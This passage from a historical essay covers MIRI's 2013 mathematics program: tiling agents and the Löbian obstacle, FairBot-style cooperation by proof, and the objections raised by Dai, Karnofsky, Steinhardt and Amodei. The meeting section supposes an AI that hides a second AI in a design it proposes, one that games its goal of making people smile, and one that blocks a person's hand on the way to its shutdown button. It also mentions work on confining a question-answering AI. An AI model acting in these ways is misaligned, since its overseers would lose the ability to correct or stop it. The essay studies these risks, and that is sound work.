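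3. To get from "T has a proof that b is safe" to "b is safe", the agent needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe), for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. If T proved it for every possible action, it would also prove every possible action safe, including the disastrous ones.

The agent therefore cannot approve the successor, although an outsider who trusts T can see that the two are equally reliable. The same problem arises if the agent is only deciding whether to leave its own code unchanged.

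An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, but the sequence ends there. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have only a hundred generations of successors. Mathematicians can extend the numbering past the finite numbers, but any descending sequence still ends after finitely many steps.

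Each step also leaves the successor able to prove fewer theorems. Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero eventually, even though they can grow enormously at first. T₁ can prove this for all starting numbers at once, while T₀ can prove it only for any particular one. An AI meant to become more capable with each revision would lose the ability to prove theorems like this.

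### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors similar to itself, which can then do the same, like a pattern repeating across a floor. Yudkowsky brought a draft to MIRI's April 2013 workshop, revised it heavily based on the discussions there, and published it in June. According to MIRI, the paper took about two months of researchers' time.

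One of its remedies replaces the descending series of theories with an endless one, in which each agent's theory trusts its successor's. The simple version fails because all the theories have the same structure, so the first theory can prove that anything provable in it is also provable in the second. Since the first trusts the second, it then also trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

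Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by attaching a condition to each step. An agent using theory number n can trust the next theory only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, the condition holds at every step and can be proved in arithmetic for any particular n. It cannot be proved in arithmetic for all n at once, which blocks the step that led to the inconsistency. The agents can then go on approving successors forever. But the first theory also proves that the condition must fail somewhere, so an agent using it would conclude that set theory is inconsistent, which is an undesirable basis for an AI's decisions.

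Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student at the University of Vienna, proposed another remedy, parametric polymorphism. It adds to the theory an unknown whole number K and an axiom that, if K is greater than zero, anything the theory proves about K is true of K − 1. If a successor acts only when it can prove that its action is safe for the next K steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for at least K − 1 steps and approve the successor on that basis. Any finite value of K is consistent with the theory, so there is no fixed limit on how long the agents remain safe. But K does not correspond to anything in the world, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe a theory about it.

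The paper also discussed the probabilistic logic, but nobody had yet designed an agent that could use it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had shown that agents can keep approving successors without their trust falling below a fixed level, at least if one accepts very strange beliefs.

Later work made the setting somewhat more realistic. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Nate Soares (2014) built on a proof that certain agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. Soares showed that a causal graph, a diagram of which events affect which others, is such an environment if it has a particular structure. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced another paper on the problem, by Fallenstein and Soares.

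The obstacle concerns agents that insist on proof, so a natural response is to drop that requirement. In 2013, Armstrong, at FHI, pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their goals from one version to the next. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit him with the observation and sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. The problem was therefore still open enough to be worth working on twelve years later, and FHI had made an early contribution to what was supposedly MIRI's specialty.

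### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents to trust each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to show how two computer programs can cooperate even when each seems to have good reason not to. They developed the work at the April 2013 workshop, starting from a result by Vladimir Slepnev.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the first player's points first.

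| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the second player does, the first gets one more point by defecting: 3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0. The second player is in the same position. If both reason this way, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 2.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued that two players who know they think alike should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same decision. Later researchers made this idea precise by modeling the players as programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In April 2013, MIRI cited this work as an example of turning a philosophy problem into mathematics.

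The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, which Barasz and colleagues called CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make such a program defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it will do, but if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

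FairBot avoids both problems. It searches for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, the outcome is not obvious, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Call them F₁ and F₂. Let A be the sentence "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and B the sentence "F₂ cooperates with F₁", and let □A mean that A is provable from the axioms of arithmetic.

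1. F₁ cooperates if there is a proof that F₂ will, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so arithmetic can prove them.
2. Suppose there were a proof of "A and B". It would supply a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, B and A would then both be true.
3. Arithmetic can follow that reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. This is the condition in Löb's theorem. Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
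5. Each program's search turns up a proof that the other will cooperate. Both cooperate, and each gets 2 points.

Löb's theorem makes the argument work even though step 2 looks circular because it starts by supposing that the proof exists. By the theorem, showing that the proof would be correct if it existed is enough to show that it exists. The two programs can have different code, be written in different programming languages, and even use somewhat different axioms.

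Two FairBots cooperate, rather than both failing to find a proof and defecting, because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If two programs instead defected whenever they could prove that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would show that they both defect.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, a program that always defects, a proof that FairBot will cooperate has no effect on DefectBot, so the argument fails at the second half of step 1. Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects. If arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot finds none and defects. Each program gets 1 point, whereas a program that always cooperated would have got 0 and DefectBot 3. More generally, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

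FairBot gets 2 points against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault. To explain why, they imagined someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so it can be described as a player that always cooperates. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate with the virus in return.

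They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. The second proof uses a slightly stronger theory, ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to show that a program like FairBot would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. The table shows how many points each program gets.

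| | Exact copy of itself | Rewritten copy of itself | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others here, but no program is best against every opponent. Someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which a program might be the best of its kind, but they reported several obstacles and no satisfactory definition.

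They were also cautious about applying the result to real agents. It requires each program to see the other's true code, and the search for proofs could take impractically long. A usable FairBot would have to stop after checking all proofs up to some length, though it would still cooperate with itself if the limit were high enough. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems meant that sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

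The work on robust cooperation supports MIRI's argument about academic traction better than a comment from Timothy Gowers did. A version of the paper appeared at a workshop of AAAI-14, a large academic AI conference (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022). The 2016 paper on bounded agents extended the result to programs with limited computing power, and Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, published closely related work in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still used FairBot to explain how programs that read each other's code can cooperate. Some of this work came from people close to MIRI, but economists and computer scientists had been studying games between programs since the 1980s, so the paper also had an academic audience that did not depend on interest in Friendly AI.

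### The workshop program

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The table includes the experiment of November 2012 for comparison.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Probabilistic logic |
| April 2013 | 12 | 3 weeks | Probabilistic logic, robust cooperation and parametric polymorphism |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | The Löbian obstacle and reasoning under limited logical knowledge |
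| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory, including robust cooperation |
| November 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Same topics as July |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Same topics as July; seven technical reports |

The April workshop was supposed to show quickly which problems were tractable and which people could contribute. Only five of the twelve participants stayed for all three weeks. MIRI found the July workshop less productive per day, even though it was smaller and more focused. FHI hosted the November 2013 workshop in Oxford, and its results went into the December reports.

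MIRI's five workshops in 2013 were cheap. It had planned to spend $5,000 on each and probably spent more, since four were larger than expected. Even at twice that price, the five would have cost about $50,000 in total.

The 55 places were filled by 35 researchers, so many must have come more than once. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, but only three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. Almost all were under 30. MIRI was attracting talented people early in their careers, and it recognized that more experienced researchers would know more existing results and be better at preparing journal papers.

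MIRI received 227 serious applications between June, when it put its application form online, and the end of the year. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. It was still processing another 47 applications. About half of the 23 had had little or no previous contact with MIRI, so the open call brought in roughly a dozen new people in six months, a respectable number for a subject that few mathematicians had heard of.

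Recruitment was probably the program's clearest success. At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. It expected to hire two of the year's workshop participants in the first half of 2014, one of whom was waiting for a visa. By June, MIRI had two new researchers and credited the workshops with finding them. It did not name them in its plan, but they were almost certainly Soares and Fallenstein. Soares had reached the level needed for a workshop by working through textbooks from a reading list MIRI had posted in March 2013.

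*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* later set out MIRI's technical agenda. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote it, listed MIRI as their affiliation. The paper has sections on decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and trust in one's successors. The workshops had therefore supplied much of the agenda as well as the people who wrote it.

The program was less successful at creating a field outside MIRI. Muehlhauser had hoped that people who learned about the problems at workshops would go on to work on them independently, but fewer did than he expected. Newcomers also struggled during the workshops, even though each opened with a day or two of tutorials.

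One reason was that outsiders found the work hard to follow. Muehlhauser reported that the strongest researchers he approached often complained that it was too informal, or that understanding it took more effort than they were willing to make. Another was that people could know the mathematics without knowing which questions mattered. He thought someone writing for a mathematics journal could spend all day on something very close to a Friendly AI problem and produce nothing useful for Friendly AI.

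After a year, MIRI's mathematics was about as hard for newcomers to catch up on as its strategy research, and for much the same reason. Muehlhauser noted that Yudkowsky had made far more progress on Friendly AI between 2000 and 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013, but had published little of it. Much of the work was still to put those ideas into a form that other people could use.

MIRI first tried to save researchers' time. Yudkowsky explained the next open problem informally in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and several others turned the explanation into clearer posts for LessWrong. MIRI also hoped to hire more writers. In June 2014 it separated teaching from research. It planned to hold tutorials in several cities and to keep funding MIRIx workshops, which other people organized. Its own research workshops, beginning with one in May, would be mostly or entirely for people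 who had long followed the work.

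## The 2013 objections to putting mathematics before strategy

In the autumn of 2013 MIRI defended its choice in two long discussions. Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that MIRI should put more into strategy research and that its mathematics might do harm. Holden Karnofsky and two young scientists from Stanford questioned whether it was the right mathematics and whether mathematicians were the right people to do it, but they barely discussed strategy research.

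### Dai on the neglect of strategy

The exchange with Dai took place in early September, in the comments on his older post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (Dai, 2012). In the post, Dai had accepted that it was too early to rule out building a Friendly AI, but he worried that the people investigating its feasibility might overestimate their abilities, carry on because they had already invested so much, or grow attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. Even if the team decided to give up, a member who disagreed could leave with its dangerous knowledge and start another AI project.

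Commenters suggested safeguards, such as testers dedicated to finding faults in the engineers' work, or rival teams that attack each other's designs, as cryptographers do when choosing a standard. Muehlhauser thought these ideas reasonable but had little to add, because MIRI was still years from recruiting such a team. Dai answered that every suggestion would at least double the cost of a project that already had to compete with less careful ones. He concluded that working on Friendly AI at that point would do little good compared with the harm of bringing dangerous AI closer.

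He then asked why MIRI was promoting Friendly AI work so hard while making "almost no efforts" to interest people in strategy. He thought too few talented people worked on strategy, and he saw no danger in attracting more. He suggested that MIRI hold workshops on it, or at least write about it on LessWrong and join the discussion when other people did.

Muehlhauser replied that "almost no efforts" was wrong. He had begun a series on strategy, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, and was interviewing experts and supervising research that MIRI had not yet published. MIRI had paid Carl Shulman's salary for years, and most of its publications were about strategy. Dai admitted that he followed LessWrong more closely than MIRI's blog. Muehlhauser's reply was fair about MIRI's output, but Dai was asking mainly about recruitment, where MIRI's effort was one-sided.

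They also disagreed about how much effort strategy research took. Muehlhauser believed that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had found most of the easy insights over the previous 15 years. Bostrom's book had taken many person-years, and Muehlhauser wasn't sure that it contained anything new to insiders. He thought that Yudkowsky's paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion and a related report by the researcher Katja Grace had also taken a lot of work and only set up the problem. He argued that mathematics produced other benefits along with some strategic progress.

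Dai offered his own writing as a counterexample. He found it fairly easy to turn his strategic thoughts into blog posts, and readers liked them. Muehlhauser had the impression that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of those ideas. He said that people at MIRI's strategy meetings very quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years but nobody had written down.

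Muehlhauser was counting insights that would be new to three or four people, which were certainly hard to produce, while Dai was counting arguments that the public could read, which were easy to produce. Dai's measure seems better for building a field, since outsiders can't check an argument that nobody has written down. He pointed out that this made the private arguments a poor guide even for MIRI's own strategy. He asked whether it wasn't "crazy" for Yudkowsky and Shulman to have thought of so much and written down so little, and Muehlhauser agreed.

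### The charge of inconsistency

Dai then quoted the April 2013 plan's statement that it was unclear whether more expository work would have high value, and asked how that could be right if so many important arguments were unwritten.

Muehlhauser replied that he had left out a qualification, and in September he edited the April post so that MIRI's plan referred to expository work "of the kind we can easily purchase". He meant introductions to the basics, which at least 20 people could write, some of them cheaply. It was much harder to pay for write-ups of what the insiders knew, which he had been trying to get done since he arrived at MIRI in April 2011. More pay would not make Yudkowsky or Shulman write faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up the notes had mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing himself. The few others who could do it, such as Nick Beckstead at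 FHI, were busy with other valuable work.

The new wording removes the contradiction, and the history behind it is a reply to the suggestion that MIRI should simply have paid someone to write the ideas down. But that history also shows that the scarce resource was Yudkowsky's and Shulman's time, and MIRI was directing Yudkowsky's toward mathematics. Muehlhauser replied that every use of that time competed with others. When he asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI, for instance, their most common answer was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

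Dai thought newcomers offered a way around the shortage. He argued that they needed to catch up only with what was public, not with what the insiders knew privately, and that MIRI was wrongly discouraging them by suggesting otherwise. This was probably his best argument, because it required nothing from Yudkowsky or Shulman. Another commenter added that it would be useful for people to rediscover and publish even 5 percent of what the insiders had worked out. Muehlhauser doubted that most people could rediscover much of it, but he agreed that he didn't want to discourage them, and mentioned data on the intelligence explosion that anyone with the ability and resources could collect.

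Muehlhauser did try one small experiment, posting rough notes on 27 September about whether making people more intelligent would improve the odds of a Friendly AI. Some of the discussion was about whether atheism becomes more common at very high IQs. He reported that the experiment seemed to have failed, but one post is not much evidence either way, and the commenter who had encouraged him found the post useful.

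By February 2014 MIRI had moved partway toward Dai's position by favoring exposition over new strategy research, though it relied on Oxford for much of that exposition. Muehlhauser had told Dai that Beckstead's dissertation helped and that Bostrom's book would too. But after reading the nearly finished draft of the book, Muehlhauser guessed that it covered about 20 percent of the strategic work done at or near MIRI and FHI, up from his earlier guess of 5 percent.

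### Whether the mathematics could do harm

Dai also objected to the mathematics itself. He feared that people who took up a Friendly AI problem because it was important would keep working on it because it was interesting, even after it turned out to help with building AI in general. Some might find they had to solve a problem in ordinary AI first, and switch to that. Their papers would attract others who cared only about the technical questions. If MIRI later decided the work was too dangerous, Dai asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?"

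Muehlhauser said he understood the worry and passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it when Dai came to town a few days later. A commenter in a related discussion had answered more directly that MIRI's work on self-reference seemed much more relevant to keeping an AI's goals stable than to making it intelligent. This fairly described the theorems MIRI had published, which no one yet knew how to use in a working system. But remarks at the October meeting gave Dai some support. Yudkowsky estimated there that only 10 percent of the work on a Friendly AI would concern its values, and the rest would be building it to an unusually rigorous standard. Muehlhauser said that people could use knowledge of Friendly AI to build general AI, and he expected that someone would do so.

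Dai also feared that an AI whose values were nearly right might care about people in a terrible way, for example by maximizing suffering, whereas an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would be indifferent to them. So when Muehlhauser asked whether he wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40, Dai said that this wasn't clear.

Suppose a Friendly AI has a value of 1, an indifferent one 0 and a near miss −B. An attempt at Friendly AI that raises the chance of success by s and the chance of a near miss by m is worth making only if s > B × m. If a near miss is ten times as bad as success is good, an attempt that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success must add less than half a point to the chance of a near miss.

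Muehlhauser accepted the point. He said that the key questions were how much an attempt would raise the risk and what tradeoff people should accept, and he expected technical work to answer the first better than any other research could. He also doubted that even Yudkowsky would go ahead if the evidence of danger grew. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai (2013) was less hopeful about what a Friendly AI team could know. Dai argued that the team would need correct and complete answers to a wide range of philosophical problems and that, given the record of past attempts to solve such problems, it was very unlikely to have them.

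He therefore proposed research that assumed people might have to use an imperfect AI to prevent something worse. Muehlhauser said that this was not MIRI's focus but that Shulman had spent a lot of time on it, and that he was "quite happy for FHI to be working on that kind of thing". This is the clearest case in the exchange of Muehlhauser leaving a subject to Oxford, though he only expressed approval and did not claim that FHI had agreed to do the work.

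### The meeting of 27 October 2013

Karnofsky, who had interviewed MIRI's staff for GiveWell in 2011, initiated the second discussion. He told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he often talked with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei about how bad MIRI's strategy was, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there.

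MIRI (2014) published the 62-page edited transcript the following January with a list of twelve disagreements. Steinhardt drafted the list, and Yudkowsky rewrote several of his own positions because he thought the draft expressed them poorly. The participants dropped a couple of points whose wording they couldn't agree on.

None of the twelve is about whether MIRI should do strategy research. In Open Philanthropy's copy of the transcript, FHI comes up only once. Muehlhauser mentions strategy research, community building and rationality training and says that "now those are being done by other groups", but nobody asks how well the other groups are doing them.

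He made the remark while explaining how his reasons differed from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had essentially one reason, which was that civilization was not solving the problem and he didn't expect that to change, so MIRI should gather people who could solve it. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of presenting finished results to some AI project 30 years later, because the project would need to have taken safety seriously from the beginning. The project didn't have to be MIRI's own, but he wanted a community that did research rather than one that influenced other people.

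Muehlhauser was less certain how AI would develop, and he had more reasons for putting mathematics first. He agreed that no one else would do the technical work, but he also wanted the strategic lessons, talented recruits and academic attention he expected it to bring. Most of these would be useful even if MIRI never came close to building a Friendly AI, and he had told Dai that a nonprofit's chances of building one before the world built some other general AI looked "pretty slim". At the meeting he called these slim chances a reasonable objection to MIRI's plan. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really think in those terms, but saw the problem and tried to direct resources toward it.

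Yudkowsky's case for mathematics would have been the same if FHI had not existed. Muehlhauser's depended more on what others did, because it was partly about how to use MIRI's effort when they were active. His longer list of reasons also drew a warning from a LessWrong commenter that it is a bad sign to find new reasons for something one has already decided to do. Muehlhauser answered that the reasons were much the same as those that had changed his mind about strategy research.

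### Building safety in from the start

Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how a system will behave choose a different architecture from engineers who only want it to work. He thought the quickest route to general AI was probably a messy combination of machine learning and other methods, very unlike a system designed for safety.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in an AI's development someone could add it. Building it in from the start would require the least technical work but much more outreach. If he was right, MIRI's plan was awkward because it insisted on safety from the start while cutting MIRI's own outreach.

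To test Yudkowsky's position, Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system based on statistical learning and about as good as the human visual cortex, supposing Google released one in 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use it if its learning algorithm was well understood and it made no decisions about what to do. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about those that rewrite the AI, where one error could permanently change its purpose. This was a more moderate position than Amodei had taken him to hold, which was that everything must be built for safety from the lowest level up.

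Karnofsky objected to the timing. He thought people had almost no chance of solving Friendly AI without better tools, and he wanted to wait for more advanced AI that could help. One possibility was a system like Google Maps, which recommends a plan and leaves people to decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast to allow this, and that a system able to help might not be safe.

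He gave the example of people asking such a system to design a facility for curing malaria. The design might include the beginnings of a second AI, labeled as an efficiency improvement, with an explanation too difficult for anyone to follow. Amodei expected the system's own forecasts to reveal the second AI, since the future would look different with it. Yudkowsky answered that someone might have prevented the system from forecasting more than a year ahead, as a safety measure.

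Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because people found it easier to make an AI's internal workings transparent. Amodei called that the "linchpin" of the debate. MIRI's theorems were of little help on this question, because the answer depends on what real systems are like inside.

### Testing and proof

Steinhardt believed that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods probably wouldn't scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees only within the conditions they covered. If 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel are all good, the next is very likely to be good too. But an AI that becomes superintelligent is in a new situation, so its earlier record is like a sample from a different barrel.

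His example was an AI that has made people happy in 10,000 trials. It actually pursues smiles, and so far it has only been able to get them by making people happy. Once it can produce smiles directly, it fills the world with smiling faces.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They thought such a badly designed system would fail long before it became dangerous, because ordinary circumstances also change all the time. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. When a system has false beliefs, its predictions fail and the parts that work correctly can detect the error, but if a tenth of its values are wrong, it may never observe anything that reveals the mistake.

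Self-modification makes the problem worse because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1 percent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. Yudkowsky wanted something like proof for self-modification so that the risk would not recur with every change.

He wanted to prove theorems about the AI's own reasoning, including its reasoning with probabilities, and not about the outside world, for which he considered logic a poor fit. Muehlhauser added that the builders of a Mars probe already combine methods by testing some parts, proving properties of others and including backup hardware. Steinhardt agreed that a superintelligence would need far more work than that, but he thought it should not rely entirely on formal proof. In January, Fox and Sotala (2013)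 had similarly argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that even a provably friendly design would involve compromises and errors when people built it, so it would need the same protections as a less rigorous one. They also thought that an unconstrained project would probably finish first.

Yudkowsky conceded more about the Löbian obstacle than Steinhardt expected. He said that it was not a big obstacle to AI, that it might have a simple solution nobody had thought of, and that the eventual theory might avoid it. He valued it because it was a precise problem about self-reference that other people could work on, and he said such problems were extremely hard to find. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn what it ought to value. Yudkowsky's explanation is a sensible reason to start research with the obstacle, but it implies that solving it would not necessarily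 bring anyone much closer to a safe AI.

Near the end he suggested another problem: design an agent that rewites itself in pursuit of a goal but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed an agent that does as well as it can while always obeying a shutdown signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an agent would still block a person's hand on the way to the button. Steinhardt agreed, but thought this harder version depended on other problems that people should solve first. Nobody mentioned utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed at FHI three years earlier as a way to make an AI not care whether some event happens. Yudkowsky may have thought it inadequate, but he said only that he didn't know how to solve the problem.

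### Whom to recruit

Steinhardt wasn't sure mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people in Steinhardt's field who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics would pay attention. He thought the problem was too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself and needed a whole field of brilliant academics, comparable to string theory.

Yudkowsky said that people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI rarely tried to break them, as specialists in computer security routinely do. Karnofsky suspected that these people weren't taking the problem seriously. He thought academics mainly lacked cause neutrality, the willingness to choose a problem for its importance. If they took up Friendly AI for any other reason, he expected them to bring their usual habits of criticism to it.

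Amodei found Yudkowsky's evidence circular, because it came entirely from a subject that hardly anyone had studied. Steinhardt thought MIRI should not judge newcomers by the proposals they made in their first 100 hours. Yudkowsky replied that he was reporting what he had seen and had no firm theory to explain it. He also cited Benja Fallenstein, who had put many weeks into the work, as someone who might be learning the skill.

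They also disagreed about how much work MIRI had to do on a problem before outsiders could help. Amodei thought a description in ordinary English and an argument for why the problem mattered would be enough. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else could take it on. Steinhardt conceded that more people would join in if MIRI did most of the work first.

Newcomers had difficulty at MIRI's workshops, which gives Yudkowsky's position some support. But most of the participants with doctorates were mathematicians, so the workshops don't show whether AI researchers would have done better.

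Steinhardt returned to the subject with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014. According to the transcript from MIRI (2014), he thought differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger barrier than the amount people had to learn. He would start with the harm that badly engineered systems can do and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper with that framing, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said some people were not excited about it.

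### Which objections FHI could have met

Of these objections, Dai's complaint about strategy bears most directly on the division of labor. FHI could have answered it by doing and publishing enough strategy research. In his replies, Muehlhauser relied on Oxford for Bostrom's book, Beckstead's writing and research on imperfect AI, but he gave no evidence that FHI had enough people for all this. Most FHI researchers had obligations to their funders.

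Yudkowsky thought it was hard to rally people behind safety, partly because the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had tried to engage academics and, in his view, failed. Karnofsky and Amodei expected it to be fairly easy, and Amodei cited NASA's attention to asteroids. If they were right, the outreach MIRI was leaving to FHI and Cambridge was worth more than Yudkowsky supposed. Stuart Russell's involvement, which FHI credited to its own efforts, is some evidence for their view.

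The disputes over proof, the Löbian obstacle and the choice of recruits were only about the mathematics. Steinhardt's objections would have been just as strong if Oxford had done more strategy research or MIRI had kept a large strategy program of its own. The same is true of Dai's fear that technical work would speed up dangerous AI, though strategists at either institute could at least have studied the size of that risk.

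Neither discussion changed MIRI's course. In June 2014 MIRI said that its reasons remained largely the same and that it was more confident in them. It cited progress, outreach and outside interest in support, but these were not relevant to Dai's question about how to stop the work if it proved dangerous.

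## Strategy research at Oxford and the writing of Superintelligence

FHI took up AI strategy before MIRI left it. When MIRI announced its turn to mathematics in April 2013, Bostrom had been working on what became *Superintelligence* for about four years, and FHI had been recruiting people to study the subject for more than a year.

According to Sandberg, an FHI study group discussed the book as Bostrom wrote it, and its members also wrote their own papers. Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded DeepMind, spoke at the January 2011 conference where FHI circulated the manuscript.

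Bostrom's CV lists three papers on AI from 2012. "The Superintelligent Will" combined the orthogonality thesis with the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival. "Thinking Inside the Box", written with Armstrong and Sandberg, was about how to use and control an AI that only answers questions.

Bostrom wrote the third paper, "How Hard is AI?", with Shulman, who was then at MIRI. They examined the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution managed it. But even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve lives on such a planet, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence that it was easy.

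FHI also had money for the subject, because in 2011 Oxford's Martin School agreed to pay for a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, with Bostrom as director. *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, a notice on LessWrong, called it roughly a spin-off of FHI that would study the risks of AI and nanotechnology and the order in which technologies should arrive. One reader was pleased that the Singularity Institute's "brand" of research had reached Oxford. Another replied that visitors from the Singularity Institute had joined the discussions behind Armstrong's work on confining an AI.

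The programme soon began hiring. In January 2012, Sandberg's post *Oxford* (Sandberg, 2012) shared an advertisement for a three-year fellowship in machine superintelligence. The next month, *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* advertised a one-year position on the socio-economic impacts of new technology, and FHI told applicants that the work would also cover strategic impacts.

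| Event at Oxford | Date | Distance from MIRI's April 2013 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom begins the book | 2009 | About 4 years before |
| FHI circulates a manuscript | January 2011 | 27 months before |
| FHI advertises the superintelligence fellowship | January 2012 | 15 months before |
| FHI advertises the post on socio-economic impacts | February 2012 | 14 months before |
| Oxford University Press publishes the book | July 2014 | 15 months after |

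MIRI's decision came too late to explain any of this except the publication date, and Bostrom would presumably have finished the book anyway. The decision might still have led FHI to do more strategy work afterwards than it otherwise would have. FHI's budget and its appeals to donors are better evidence of whether it did than the book's history.

### Paths to superintelligence

An early chapter list for *Superintelligence* from Oxford University Press has 13 chapters. Several, including "Roads to Superintelligence", "Singularity Dynamics" and "Decisive Strategic Advantage?", are about strategy. Five others, from "The Control Problem" to "Design Choices", are about how to control a superintelligence and what it should value. Bostrom renamed and added chapters before publication, but the book still covered strategy, control and values.

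Bostrom considered five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks of people and machines. He thought having several paths made it more likely that at least one would succeed. He also thought machines would eventually have enormous advantages over brains, because people can copy and edit software and give it more memory or faster processors.

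This part of the book drew on FHI's older projects on brain emulation and human enhancement. Shulman and Bostrom also wrote a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence, which makes the early enhancement work look less like a detour.

### How fast a takeoff would be

Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the period between an AI reaching roughly human ability and becoming far superior to people. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. People would have no time to respond to a fast takeoff and would have to rely on earlier preparations.

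His argument about speed starts from a simple ratio.

1. A system's intelligence, I, grows faster when more skilled effort goes into improving it and more slowly when improvements are harder to find. Bostrom called the effort "optimization power", O, and the difficulty "recalcitrance", R. The rate of growth is O/R.
2. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Call their contribution c. If c and R stay constant, the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year.
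3. Eventually the system can do some of the work itself. Suppose its contribution is equal to its intelligence. Total effort is then c + I, and the rate of growth is (c + I)/R.
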